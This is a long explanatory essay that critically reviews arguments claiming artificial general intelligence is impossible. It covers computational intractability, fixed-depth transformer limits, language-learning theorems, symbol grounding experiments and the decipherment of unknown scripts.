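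The low success bar causes another problem, because a trivial program can meet it. Suppose a program responds to every situation with "Sorry, could you say that again?" and people might say this in one situation out of a thousand. A random string of characters is almost never something a person would say, so the program beats chance by about one in a thousand. That satisfies the formula unless the share of such situations falls very quickly as situations get longer. Dr. Ingenia's task is therefore trivial for actual human behaviour, which contradicts the claim by van Rooij and colleagues that existing AI systems fail even this low standard.

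𝒟 is not completely arbitrary, because a computer has to be able to sample from it quickly. According to Guerzhoy, the paper and a post by van Rooij on X both imply that this restriction matters. But it excludes very little. Cryptographic hash functions are quick to run, yet they scramble their input so thoroughly that the output looks random, and nobody knows how to learn them from examples. Human chess moves have at least some structure, because they follow the rules of chess.

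A better defence might start by noting that people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, which van Rooij and colleagues mention for another purpose. Human behaviour would then include computing hash functions by hand. Guerzhoy considers this and replies that the learning problem may become easier if the examples include the written steps. Without the steps, the problem becomes unnatural, like predicting someone's encrypted messages without their secret key. He also doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms, rather than ones similar to existing code.

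To repair the proof, someone would need a precise definition of "human-like", because nobody can prove a theorem about a distribution they haven't specified. They would also have to consider inductive bias, the kinds of pattern a learning method favours. No method can learn everything, but the 2012 network could learn photographs because its design suited them. Maybe nobody will ever find a design that suits human behaviour equally well, but no one has proved this.

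Van Rooij and colleagues also describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because Dr. Ingenia has perfect data and real engineers don't. Perfect data makes the task easier, but having to succeed on every distribution makes it harder, so the result isn't a lower bound.

Their objection to people who call AGI inevitable is stronger. No theorem guarantees that machine learning will produce AGI, as Guerzhoy agrees, but the lack of a guarantee is not evidence that it will fail.

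### Modelling a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI would need a mathematical model of human cognition that nobody can obtain. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), their latest restatement of the argument, they base this claim on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one instance of it for a long time gives the same average as looking at many instances at once.

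They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the money grows by 5% per round. But a win and a loss together multiply it by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% per round. After 100 rounds, the average is about 130 times the original stake, while the typical player has about half a percent of the stake left.

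Statistical learning theory assumes that a system will meet the same kind of data in use as in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its environment are non-ergodic, so that the data will always differ and good results in training do not guarantee good performance later.

However, anyone can model the gamble exactly. A program could estimate the two multipliers from past rounds and work out that a player should stop. Non-ergodicity alone therefore doesn't make a process impossible to model or learn. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and reply that the example does not generalise to real complex systems. They say that modelling needs regularity, by which they mean recurrent patterns. The obstacle is then the absence of such patterns, which needs its own evidence. They also accept that language models contain a model of mostly correct syntax, so at least some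 human behaviour has patterns that machines can learn.

People also meet situations unlike their past ones, and they are not guaranteed to cope. Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to such situations "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. But they are strict materialists, so in their view some physical process in the brain produces these responses. They would need to show that no machine could contain a process with the same effect.

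One common objection is that the brain is a physical system, so a powerful enough computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that nobody can obtain the equations and the starting state for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. They do not claim that the brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if we knew them. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain could not predict an open environment. This is surely true, but the person being simulated can't predict it either. A simulation that forecast just as badly as that person would still match them, and many definitions of AGI require only that.

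Landgrebe and Smith's own definition requires more. In a passage of their book that Rapaport quotes, they write that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI meant to replace humans in complex tasks. Rapaport asks whether humans always make exact predictions in such tasks. The book's examples of failures from inadequate models include a machine that misses a pun or responds to an urgent cry for help with a routine question. Rapaport notes that people also miss puns and can fail to respond properly in an emergency.

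The book claims that modelling complex systems is impossible, not just beyond current methods, and compares this result to the halting problem. But Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that a program could solve that problem in every case, and Rapaport points out that the book has no comparable proof. It surveys existing methods and cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the revolution in mathematics that such modelling would need. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus.

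In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith move towards a weaker claim. They write that the possibility of simulation in principle is compatible with the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. This rules out AGI with the knowledge and measurements we have, but not in principle. They still conclude that no machine will ever achieve it.

A model can also leave out most of a system and still be useful. Rapaport borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, that a balloonist doesn't need to apply the laws of mechanics to every atom of gas in the balloon. Rapaport treats it as an open research question whether a partial model of cognition would be good enough for human-level behaviour. But Landgrebe and Smith need to show that no partial model would be, and this doesn't follow from the impossibility of a complete one.

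Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the evidence from benchmarks, standard sets of test problems. They cite OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Several models could also reproduce some reference solutions from memory. Memorisation inflates scores, while tests that reject correct solutions lower them, so the audit doesn't simply show that models are worse than they seemed. Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed benchmarks are not evidence that AGI is impossible.

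They do make one testable prediction, that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of words that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, because most paragraph-long requests are sequences that nobody has written before, and language models answer many of them well. A more serious version would have to specify how different the new material must be.

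### Fixed depth and written steps

Another group of proofs concerns transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a transformer passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes many tokens in parallel but depends on the results of the layer before it. A single pass can therefore contain only a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the text is.

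A network of fixed depth is suited to multiplying two large tables of numbers, because each entry of the result can be worked out separately. It is not suited to following a ball under one of five cups while someone swaps the cups a thousand times. Following the ball takes far less arithmetic, with just one easy step per swap, but each step depends on the one before.

Computer scientists describe this limit with TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve if their components can check whether most of their inputs are "on". According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results tend to place transformers without intermediate steps in this class. TC⁰ includes multiplying matrices of whole numbers. It probably doesn't include following the ball through any number of swaps, but nobody has proved this.

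The limit changes if the model can write down intermediate results, known as a chain of thought, and read them back. It can record where the ball is after each swap, so each pass has to deal with only one swap. According to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) showed that the gain depends on the number of steps. If that number can be polynomial, meaning that it grows like some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube, the model can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

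A transformer can simulate any Turing machine, and so any computer program, if there is no limit on the number of steps. It uses the tokens it writes to keep track of the machine's state and memory.

| What counts as the system | What it can compute |
|---|---|
| A transformer making a single pass | Problems in TC⁰ |
| A transformer that writes a polynomial number of intermediate steps | Exactly the problems in P |
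| A transformer with no limit on intermediate steps | Anything a computer can compute |

These results show what idealised transformers could do with the right internal settings. They don't show that training would find those settings, so they aren't evidence that a particular model will solve a particular problem. But they refute the claim that fixed depth makes such problems impossible for a model that can write out its reasoning.

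Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, draw a much more negative conclusion about AI agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with little or no supervision. They calculate that a model performs roughly N² × d operations in one pass over a text of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, whatever the text says. For example, a small Llama model they ran always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt. They argue that a model can't correctly carry out any task that requires more operations than this. Their theorem states that if a prompt contains a task whose number of operations grows at least as fast as the cube of its size, a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate".

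Their examples don't support this very well. One is multiplying two square tables of numbers with the standard method, which takes a million multiplications for 100-by-100 tables. But the prompt has to contain all 20,000 numbers, so N is at least 20,000 and N² is at least 400 million. A single pass therefore involves more arithmetic than the task.

Another example is counting the different strings of length k that someone can make from a given set of tokens. Sikka and Sikka say that a language model can't do this correctly, because listing all the strings takes exponential time. But with two tokens, the answer is 2^k, which can be computed without listing the strings.

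They also discuss checking whether a route through 20 cities is the shortest possible, which they say means comparing about 10¹⁷ routes. A 1962 method that stores the best way to visit each subset of the cities gives the exact answer in roughly 400 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

A more basic problem is that the limit applies to one pass, while a model makes a new pass for every token it writes. Sikka and Sikka doubt that models trained to reason in writing can overcome the limit because, they say, the basic operation is still the same and the number of tokens available for reasoning is far too small for many complex tasks. The unchanged operation isn't an obstacle in itself, because many small steps can add up to a large computation, as they do for a person with pencil and paper. Merrill and Sabharwal's result confirms this for transformers.

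The limit on tokens is real. Sikka and Sikka point to a study by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed at large versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another. Moving 20 disks takes at least 1,048,575 moves, and a model might well run out of tokens before writing them all. But this limit comes from the length of the answer and affects anyone who has to write it out. A person making one move per second would need 12 days without a break.

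Tools also change the result, because an agent that can run code needs only a few lines to generate all the moves of the puzzle or to check the route through 20 cities. Sikka and Sikka acknowledge that developers are building composite systems to reduce the limitations, and that several language models together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". But they state their theorem for agents in general, and many agents have tools. If a definition of AGI tests a model together with its tools, as Burnell and colleagues prefer, a limit on one pass does little to settle whether AGI is possible. The limit would matter for a definition that allowed neither tools nor written reasoning, but that would be like testing people only on what they can answer instantly.

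The theorem also depends on Sikka and Sikka's definition of hallucination, which includes correct answers that a model gives without properly carrying out the computation. An agent could therefore be right every time and still "unavoidably hallucinate". This might matter for a definition of AGI based on inner process, but not for one based on performance.

### Hard problems with easy cases

Intractability proofs usually concern the worst case. They show that no method is both fast and correct on every input, but most inputs may still be easy. For example, satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, is NP-hard in general, but there is a fast method that always works if each condition involves at most two variables. Guerzhoy compares the Ingenia theorem to calling a particular set of conditions hard to satisfy because the general problem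 is hard, without first looking at the conditions. Rapaport similarly points out that people do solve some versions of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities.

NP-hardness also describes how a problem's difficulty grows with its size, but doesn't specify the size at which the problem becomes infeasible. Van Rooij and colleagues go beyond the theorem when they infer that situations of medium or large size would take an astronomical amount of resources.

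Worst-case proofs are still useful against claims of perfection. A proof can refute the promise of an agent that quickly and correctly checks any program for errors, however advanced the agent is. Rare failures also matter a lot when an opponent can choose the inputs, but much less for a definition of AGI that allows some errors on ordinary tasks. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), whose title makes the same distinction, cites a proof that uses the halting problem to construct a case where a language model must hallucinate. A single case like this shows that errors are unavoidable, but not that users will often encounter them.

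If AGI is defined by a set of tasks and a success bar, a proof that it is impossible would have to show that any system must fail on typical tasks from the set often enough to miss the bar. Cryptographers rely on this kind of hardness, since a code is useless if an attacker can read most of the messages. Nobody has proved anything similar for the tasks that people do, and a proof would first need an exact description of those tasks and how often each one occurs.

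## Tests of whether language can be learned without experience of the world

A common argument against language models is that they learn words only from other words, so they lack grounding, the connection between words and the things, perceptions or actions they refer to. If AGI requires grounded language learning, the argument goes, no language model can be AGI. Whether a language can be learned from text alone depends largely on what "learning a language" means. Two theorems give opposite answers because one is about identifying a language and the other is about generating sentences from it.

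### Identifying a language and generating from it

In 1967 Mark Gold studied a learner that sees only example sentences. An opponent picks a language from a list of candidates and presents its sentences one by one, so that each one eventually appears. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language it is. Nobody tells the learner whether a guess is right or shows it a sentence from outside the language. The learner succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on, even if it never knows it has reached that point. Gold proved that for some simple infinite families of languages, no learner can always succeed.

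A language here is a set of strings, so numbers can stand in for sentences. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) explain Gold's result with number sequences. A smaller version of their family of languages is enough to show why the result holds. One language contains every integer, and each of the others contains only the integers from some lowest number up, such as "−3 and up".

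The opponent presents 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "0 and up". The learner has to guess this eventually, or it would fail whenever that was the right answer. The opponent then presents −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "−1 and up", then presents −2, and so on forever. The full sequence includes every whole number, so the right answer is "all whole numbers", but the learner keeps returning to wrong guesses. The argument holds however much computing power the learner has.

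Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the task so that the learner doesn't have to name the language. It only has to produce a new sentence at each step, and from some point on all its sentences must be valid. This is easy in the number family, where the learner can add one to the largest number it has seen without working out which language it is learning. The result is always valid because every language that contains a number also contains all the higher ones.

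They proved that some learner can do this for any countable list of candidates, meaning one with a first entry, a second and so on, even if it never ends. Some families are much harder than the one above. Suppose each language is a sequence with equal steps, such as 5, 8, 11, 14, plus finitely many arbitrary exceptions. All the numbers so far could be exceptions, so no new number is ever certain to be valid. But a learner that takes the two largest numbers so far and adds the difference between them to the larger will be right from some point on, because those two numbers will eventually both be larger than every exception.

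The general method checks a growing number of candidates. It keeps each one that contains every sentence seen so far and lies inside every earlier candidate that also contains them. The true language is eventually kept permanently, because any earlier candidate that doesn't contain all of it will at some point lack one of the examples. The kept candidates are nested, so once the true language is among them, the innermost is either the true language or a part of it, and every sentence in it is valid.

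The drawback is that this part can keep shrinking. In the number example, the learner never produces a negative number below the ones it has heard. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes that the definition allows a learner to leave out some valid strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, where a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs, and they compare the learner's early invalid sentences to hallucinations. They left open whether the trade-off between validity and breadth is unavoidable, according to *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024).

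Gold's theorem applies to any learner with the same evidence, human or machine. Children learn to speak, so they must have other evidence, start with a narrower set of candidates, or not need to identify their language exactly. The theorem therefore can't show that machines in particular are unable to learn a language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result doesn't show that real language models will succeed, because it sets no general limit on how many examples a learner might need.

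Neither theorem is about meaning. The learner in the number example produces valid numbers without counting anything, and a critic could say that language models similarly produce valid sentences without understanding them.

### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem using the example of someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition consists of more symbols the learner doesn't understand, so they could look up words forever without learning what any of them refer to. Harnad proposed that some words must get their meaning from the ability to recognise the things they name, and that other words can then be defined using those. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a sentence that a zebra is a striped horse.

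*Language writ large* applies this to ChatGPT. It holds that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, the capacity that connects people's words to things in the world. It suggests that some of the apparent depth of their answers might come from constraints inherent in human language at a large scale.

Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". By form they mean the observable marks of language, such as the letters in a text. They define meaning as the relation between these marks and communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to get across.

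In Bender and Koller's best-known thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is excellent at statistics and learns which replies usually follow which messages. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to use some sticks for defence. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so Bender and Koller argue that it can't give useful advice.

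If meaning is a relation between marks and communicative intent, and the training data contain only marks, the data plausibly leave out half of the relation. But meaning can be defined in other ways. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes what a speaker intends to communicate on one occasion from the standing meaning of an expression, which stays the same across contexts. "It's cold in here" has the same standing meaning whether or not the speaker wants someone to close the window, so an argument about intent doesn't automatically apply to standing meaning.

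The claim that the octopus would give itself away can be tested, because it is about behaviour. In the story, the octopus is likely to fail because it has seen only two people's messages, which may never have mentioned bears. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about bears, sticks and people in danger, so a model could give good advice about the bear and still lack meaning as Bender and Koller define it.

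The conclusion of *Climbing towards NLU* also covers fewer systems than people often assume, because the paper uses "language model" for systems trained only to predict strings. This excludes models that also learn from pictures, and arguably those that learn from people's ratings of their answers or from running the programs they write. Christopher Potts and colleagues concluded in their chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) that scepticism about future models "may be premature". They found it far from obvious that such models could ever achieve understanding, but knew of no definitive reason why they could not.

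### How much meaning a text can reveal

Bender and Koller similarly argued that source code alone doesn't show what the code does. One objection was that code often contains clues, such as tests. A programmer might set x to 3 and then write a line stating that x equals 3, and most of these statements are true. Ordinary text has similar clues. A reader of "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" can infer that the two descriptions refer to the same animal, provided that people mostly write true sentences.

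Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied what an ideal learner could work out about meaning from information about which expressions are equal. Their learner can check whether any two expressions have the same value in any context, which is more information than any real text provides. It must then give each expression a code, and a second program, which can't make these checks, must use the codes to determine whether two expressions are equal in a given context.

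A learner can give expressions with equal values the same code if each expression has the same value wherever it is valid, a property that Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. Arithmetic without variables has this property. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks whether each one equals the expression, and uses the position of the first match as the code. "2+6" and "5+3" get the same code because they have the same first match.

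But the task can be impossible if values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues built a family of languages identical to Python except for one secret number m, which differs between languages and may be infinite. Each program checks whether some number n is less than m. The learner has to determine when the result equals "True".

Suppose m is infinite and the learner stops after asking about several values of n, the largest of which is 1,000, and getting "True" each time. It would have gotten the same answers if m were 1,001, so it assigns the same codes in both cases. But the two languages differ whenever n is 1,001 or more, so the codes must be wrong for one of them. The same problem arises after any finite number of questions, because m could be one more than the largest n the learner asked about.

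The proof is correct, but it requires an unlimited range of numbers and a learner that never makes a mistake. Merrill and colleagues point out that if n has a maximum, the learner can find m by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. They also suggest that a definition allowing some errors might be closer to what people usually mean by understanding.

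The theorem also doesn't separate learners with experience from learners without it. Someone who ran these programs and watched the results would still see only a finite number of cases before having to commit to a code, so they couldn't distinguish an infinite m from a very large one either. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, but they expect these to be harder than code, partly because the meaning of words like "that" can depend on things outside the text.

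The positive result is also limited, because it shows only that an ungrounded system can sometimes reproduce the relations between meanings. The learner can identify "2+6" and "5+3" as equal even if it has never seen eight objects. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning is about identifying things in the real world, such a system can't understand it directly.

### Replies to the grounding argument

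Some philosophers think those relations make up most of meaning. In their view, a word's meaning is its conceptual role, the part it plays in reasoning with other words. Someone who knows that Thursday comes after Wednesday, that it happens once a week and that a meeting "next Thursday" can't be on a Friday knows most of what there is to know about "Thursday", and text is full of relations like these.

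Conceptual role is a less convincing answer for a word like "left". A reader can learn from text that left is the opposite of right, and that west is on your left when you face north. But both statements would still hold if someone swapped "left" with "right" and "west" with "east". A description such as "the side where most people's hearts are" helps only a reader who can examine a body. Conceptual role is therefore a good answer for some words, but probably not for the whole vocabulary.

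Another reply is that a language model's words can refer to things because the model learned them from people whose words do. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because other speakers can tell them apart. Nobody alive has met Aristotle, but people can talk about him because earlier speakers passed on the name. On this view, a model can refer to elms and Aristotle in the same way, because it got its words from the same community.

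The difficulty is that Putnam intended to use "elm" for the trees that other people call elms. If wind happened to trace the letters "elm" in the sand, they wouldn't refer to anything. Defenders of the reply therefore have to explain what a model has that the wind lacks, and if their explanation requires an intention, they return to the dispute with Bender and Koller.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Mollo and Millière try to avoid requiring an intention. Language models represent words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and the problem is how these can be about anything outside the model. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds of grounding and consider reference the central one. They argue that some models trained only on language achieve reference through the right causal history.

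Human feedback is an important part of this history because people rating a model's answers can prefer true ones. Training can then favour internal states because they match the world, and not only because they predict the next word. Mollo and Millière also think that models can achieve reference without human feedback in limited domains. They leave open whether such models understand language.

Mollo and Millière argue that a model can refer to things without perceiving them, but their argument depends on a particular theory of reference, and no behavioural test could settle whether that theory is correct. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes the more practical approach of looking for measurable differences between the concepts of a system that learned from text alone and those of a grounded one. If there are none, there is little reason to think that grounding matters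 for this question.

### Comparing word ratings

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, looked for such differences in ratings of about 4,400 English words. Psychologists had already collected ratings from 829 people in one study and 3,500 in another. The ratings covered seven features that don't directly concern the senses or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting something is. They also covered six senses, including the sense of one's own body, and actions with five parts of the body. For example, people rated how much they experience a flower by smelling it.

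Xu and colleagues gave nearly the same instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. At first the models answered that they had no body and so couldn't experience anything. Xu and colleagues therefore asked to what extent "human beings" experience each word.

They then checked whether a model's ratings were as similar to one person's as two people's ratings were to each other. The table counts the features for which they found no evidence that the model's ratings were less similar.

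| Kind of feature | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sensory or motor | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Actions | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The gap for sensory and motor features is probably real. Xu and colleagues found more differences for these features even though they had far fewer pairs of people to compare, which makes a difference harder to detect. They also repeated the analysis controlling for how concrete the words were and got a very similar pattern.

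Even so, GPT-4's results don't fit well with a fixed limit. For sight, touch and hand movements, its ratings were closer to a typical person's than another person's ratings were. This is less impressive because a model that predicts the average rating will usually agree with an individual better than a second individual does. But the text-only models GPT-3.5 and PaLM could also have gained this advantage, and they predicted the average much less accurately for the senses.

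GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features related to vision, and how strongly a feature related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini compared with PaLM, the figure was 26%. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that images help. They acknowledge that the effect is hard to isolate because the companies disclose little about training and the models may differ in many other ways.

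These models are also old. Xu and colleagues collected the GPT ratings in mid-2023, although they report that DeepSeek-V3, a later open model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

Further training on human ratings can also narrow the gap. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini this training without any new pictures, sounds or movements. They then compared how similar pairs of words were in the model's ratings and in people's, across all the senses and actions. For 1,572 English words, the correlation between the model's similarities and people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724.

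Training on Dutch ratings also raised the English result, to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's ratings for actions improved as well, so it didn't just memorise answers. But the benefit depended on the format. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers about the senses instead, its ratings did not improve on five of the 11 features.

GPT-4o-mini can process images, but before the extra training its vision ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. Image training therefore doesn't guarantee human-like ratings of visual experience. The low score may partly reflect how the model used the rating scale, since a few thousand ratings were enough to raise it so much.

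People produced the ratings that Wu and colleagues used, so the model arguably received human sensory experience second-hand. Whether that counts as grounding depends on whether inherited reference is enough or the model must perceive things itself. Either way, the experiment shows that a low score on this test doesn't prove that a model can never score high.

### Learning from a child's recordings

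Word ratings test what information a model can give about the senses. Researchers have tested a different ability, connecting a word to something in view, with models trained on recordings of children's lives.

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a small neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking hours and provided 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly from adults talking to the child.

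The network learned by association. Training moved its representations of a frame and an utterance closer together if they occurred at the same time and further apart if they did not. Its training did not specify which object a word referred to, or that words refer to objects at all.

Vong and colleagues then gave the network a word and four pictures to choose from, so guessing would score 25%. On 22 concepts in frames from the child's own surroundings, it was right 61.6% of the time. When they trained it with the pairings of frames and utterances shuffled, the score fell to 26.7%, which shows that the network had relied on words being paired with the right scenes. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 66.7% on the same test.

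The network was much less accurate on images from outside the child's home. On 64 kinds of objects photographed against a white background, it scored 34.7% and CLIP scored 99.4%. Even a system with access to perception can connect a word to the wrong thing. Adults mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand, so the network associated the word with sand.

Vong and colleagues' results suggest that simple learning methods can account for some of a child's first words. The network didn't learn as a child does, though. Its input was still frames, which probably make verbs difficult to learn, and transcripts instead of speech. It also couldn't reach for an object, look somewhere else or ask what something was called, although it benefited indirectly from the child's own choices about where to look.

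Later work used more data. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used automatic transcription to obtain about seven times as much training data, from three children. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children, 40 times the length of the original recordings. The resulting models grouped word meanings in a recognisably human-like way, but their progress during training differed substantially from children's.

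None of these networks acted on anything. Xu and colleagues mention RT-2, a 2023 Google DeepMind model that takes camera images and written instructions and outputs movements for a robot. It connects words to actions as well as to pictures. But it learned these movements from recorded demonstrations, so it didn't learn from the results of its own actions, such as dropping a cup.

### Three meanings of "grounded language learning"

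Someone who says that AGI requires grounded language learning could mean that a system must use words correctly, that it must connect them to things it perceives, or that it must learn them through interaction as a child does.

If using a language correctly counts as learning it, these arguments don't show that learning is impossible, even for a model trained only on text. Gold's theorem is about identifying a language exactly, which speakers may not need to do. Merrill and colleagues' negative result requires perfect performance over an unlimited range, which people don't achieve either. The octopus argument does predict failures in unfamiliar situations, but this is a prediction about behaviour, and it weakens as the training text describes more situations.

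Word ratings are relevant because rating how people experience a flower is a way of using words. Text-only models did badly on sensory ratings in 2023, which is evidence that they could not yet do this, and Wu and colleagues' results make it hard to treat such scores as permanent. Most of the leading models have also learned from images and human feedback, so they are not a clean test of whether text alone is enough. Their successes can refute the claim that no language model will ever use words well, but not the narrower claim about models trained only on linguistic form.

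Requiring a system to refer correctly to things it perceives does rule out some systems. A model that receives only text can't identify which object on a table is the cup, however much text about cups it was trained on. A person on the telephone can't either, unless someone describes the table. The obstacle is the missing input, so adding a camera can remove it. Even the small network built by Vong and colleagues learned some connections between words and images, and CLIP, a larger one, learned many more. If the definition counts tools as part of the system, a text-only model might also pass by calling a separate program that describes images.

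A definition also has to specify which senses it requires. People blind from birth can't identify a red object by sight, but Xu and colleagues cite research showing that they can have colour concepts similar to those of sighted people. A definition of general intelligence that requires identifying objects by sight would exclude blind people. Allowing any sense avoids this, but makes it less clear why lacking vision should disqualify a text-only model.

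The requirement that a system learn as a child does is the strictest of the three. If this means learning through one's own actions, it excludes by definition every system that learned only from a fixed collection of text or recordings, including Vong and colleagues' network. It doesn't exclude a robot that learns words while handling objects and talking to people, and none of the theorems or experiments above shows that such a robot is impossible.

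"As a child does" could also mean learning from a similar amount of language. Vong and colleagues cite estimates that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year. Xu and colleagues point out that language models read vastly more than a person hears in a lifetime. The head-camera models use realistic amounts of data, but they don't yet match children, since they do poorly on new images and their learning follows a different course. These experiments can't show that a better method would also fail. The comparison also isn't entirely fair, because the recordings leave out touch, movement and most of the child's day.

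Most performance-based definitions of AGI don't require a particular history of learning, but they can still include a test of whether a system can learn from interaction now. A tester could hand a robot several unfamiliar objects, use invented names for them in conversation, and count how many exchanges it needs before it fetches the object named. Young children's results on the same test would give a human standard.

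## Tests of deciphering unknown scripts and languages

Language models are trained on so much text that a good answer to an ordinary question may repeat one in the training data. Decipherment, which means recovering the sounds or meanings of an unread script, language or cipher, seems to avoid this problem, because no model can have memorised the translation of a text that nobody can read.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has a thought experiment about what a decipherer lacks. A detailed encyclopaedia of the world, containing a huge number of facts, is written in Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete that nobody can read. Then someone finds a short text in both Linear A and English. This text contains few facts of its own, but it lets people read the whole encyclopaedia. Armstrong contrasts this with an equally long book of random symbols. A key that turned the random book into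 true statements about the world would have to contain those statements itself. A short key is enough for the encyclopaedia because its author was describing the same world that its readers live in.

In his 2002 book *Lost Languages*, Andrew Robinson wrote that decipherment takes a mixture of logic and intuition "that computers do not (and presumably cannot) possess", as Hardesty reported in *Computer automatically deciphers ancient language* (2010). Whether he was right depends on what the decipherer has to work with. From easiest to hardest, the decipherer may face a cipher in a known language, a new language with a grammar book, a lost language with a known relative, or an unknown language in an unknown script with no bilingual text.

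### A cipher in a known language

In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for some other letter throughout the message. English has 26 letters, so there are 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Most of them turn the message into gibberish, and a codebreaker can reject those. In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out roughly how long a message has to be before only one sensible reading is left. This length is the unicity distance:

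$$U = \frac{H(K)}{D}$$

H(K) is the entropy of the key, which is the number of bits it takes to specify one. If all 26! keys are equally likely, this is log₂(26!), or about 88 bits. D is the redundancy per letter, meaning how much more predictable the language is than a random string. A random letter carries about 4.7 bits of information. A letter of English carries only about 1.5, because the letters around it often give it away, so D is about 3.2 bits:

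$$U \approx \frac{88}{3.2} \approx 28 \text{ letters}$$

That is the length of "the train to Boston leaves at nine". Each extra letter eliminates about eight in nine of the remaining wrong keys.

Nobody can decipher a message from too little text. Suppose a sender shifts each letter of a five-letter word by a separate secret amount and gets WNAIW. One set of shifts turns this back into "river" and another into "water". A codebreaker can only guess which word was sent, because the message doesn't contain enough information to tell. A longer message doesn't help if the sender keeps choosing a new random shift for every letter. Each letter then adds 4.7 bits to the key, while the redundancy of English provides only 3.2 bits of information for finding it. No system could therefore meet a definition of AGI that required it to break every cipher.

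The formula also doesn't account for the work of finding the key. A short message in a modern cipher may be enough to rule out all but one key, but nobody knows how to find that key in a reasonable time. Deciphering the message is then impossible for both people and machines because they lack the resources.

People have long solved simple substitution ciphers by counting letters, since the most common symbol in an English message probably stands for E. Computer programs can solve them too, and *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow* (Luo, Cao and Barzilay, 2019) cites work on such programs from as early as 1999. So the claim that machines can't decipher anything is false if substitution ciphers count. Supporting the same claim about harder ciphers would require an example that people can break and machines can't.

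### A new language with a grammar book

A codebreaker working on an English cipher already knows English, but someone learning a new language must also learn its words and grammar, which a book can explain. In 2024, Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar book for Kalamang and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English (*Machine Translation from One Book*). Linguists have only recently documented Kalamang, so the models had probably not seen it in training. This is close to the kind of learning that Smith-Ruiu's argument about Karakalpak left open.

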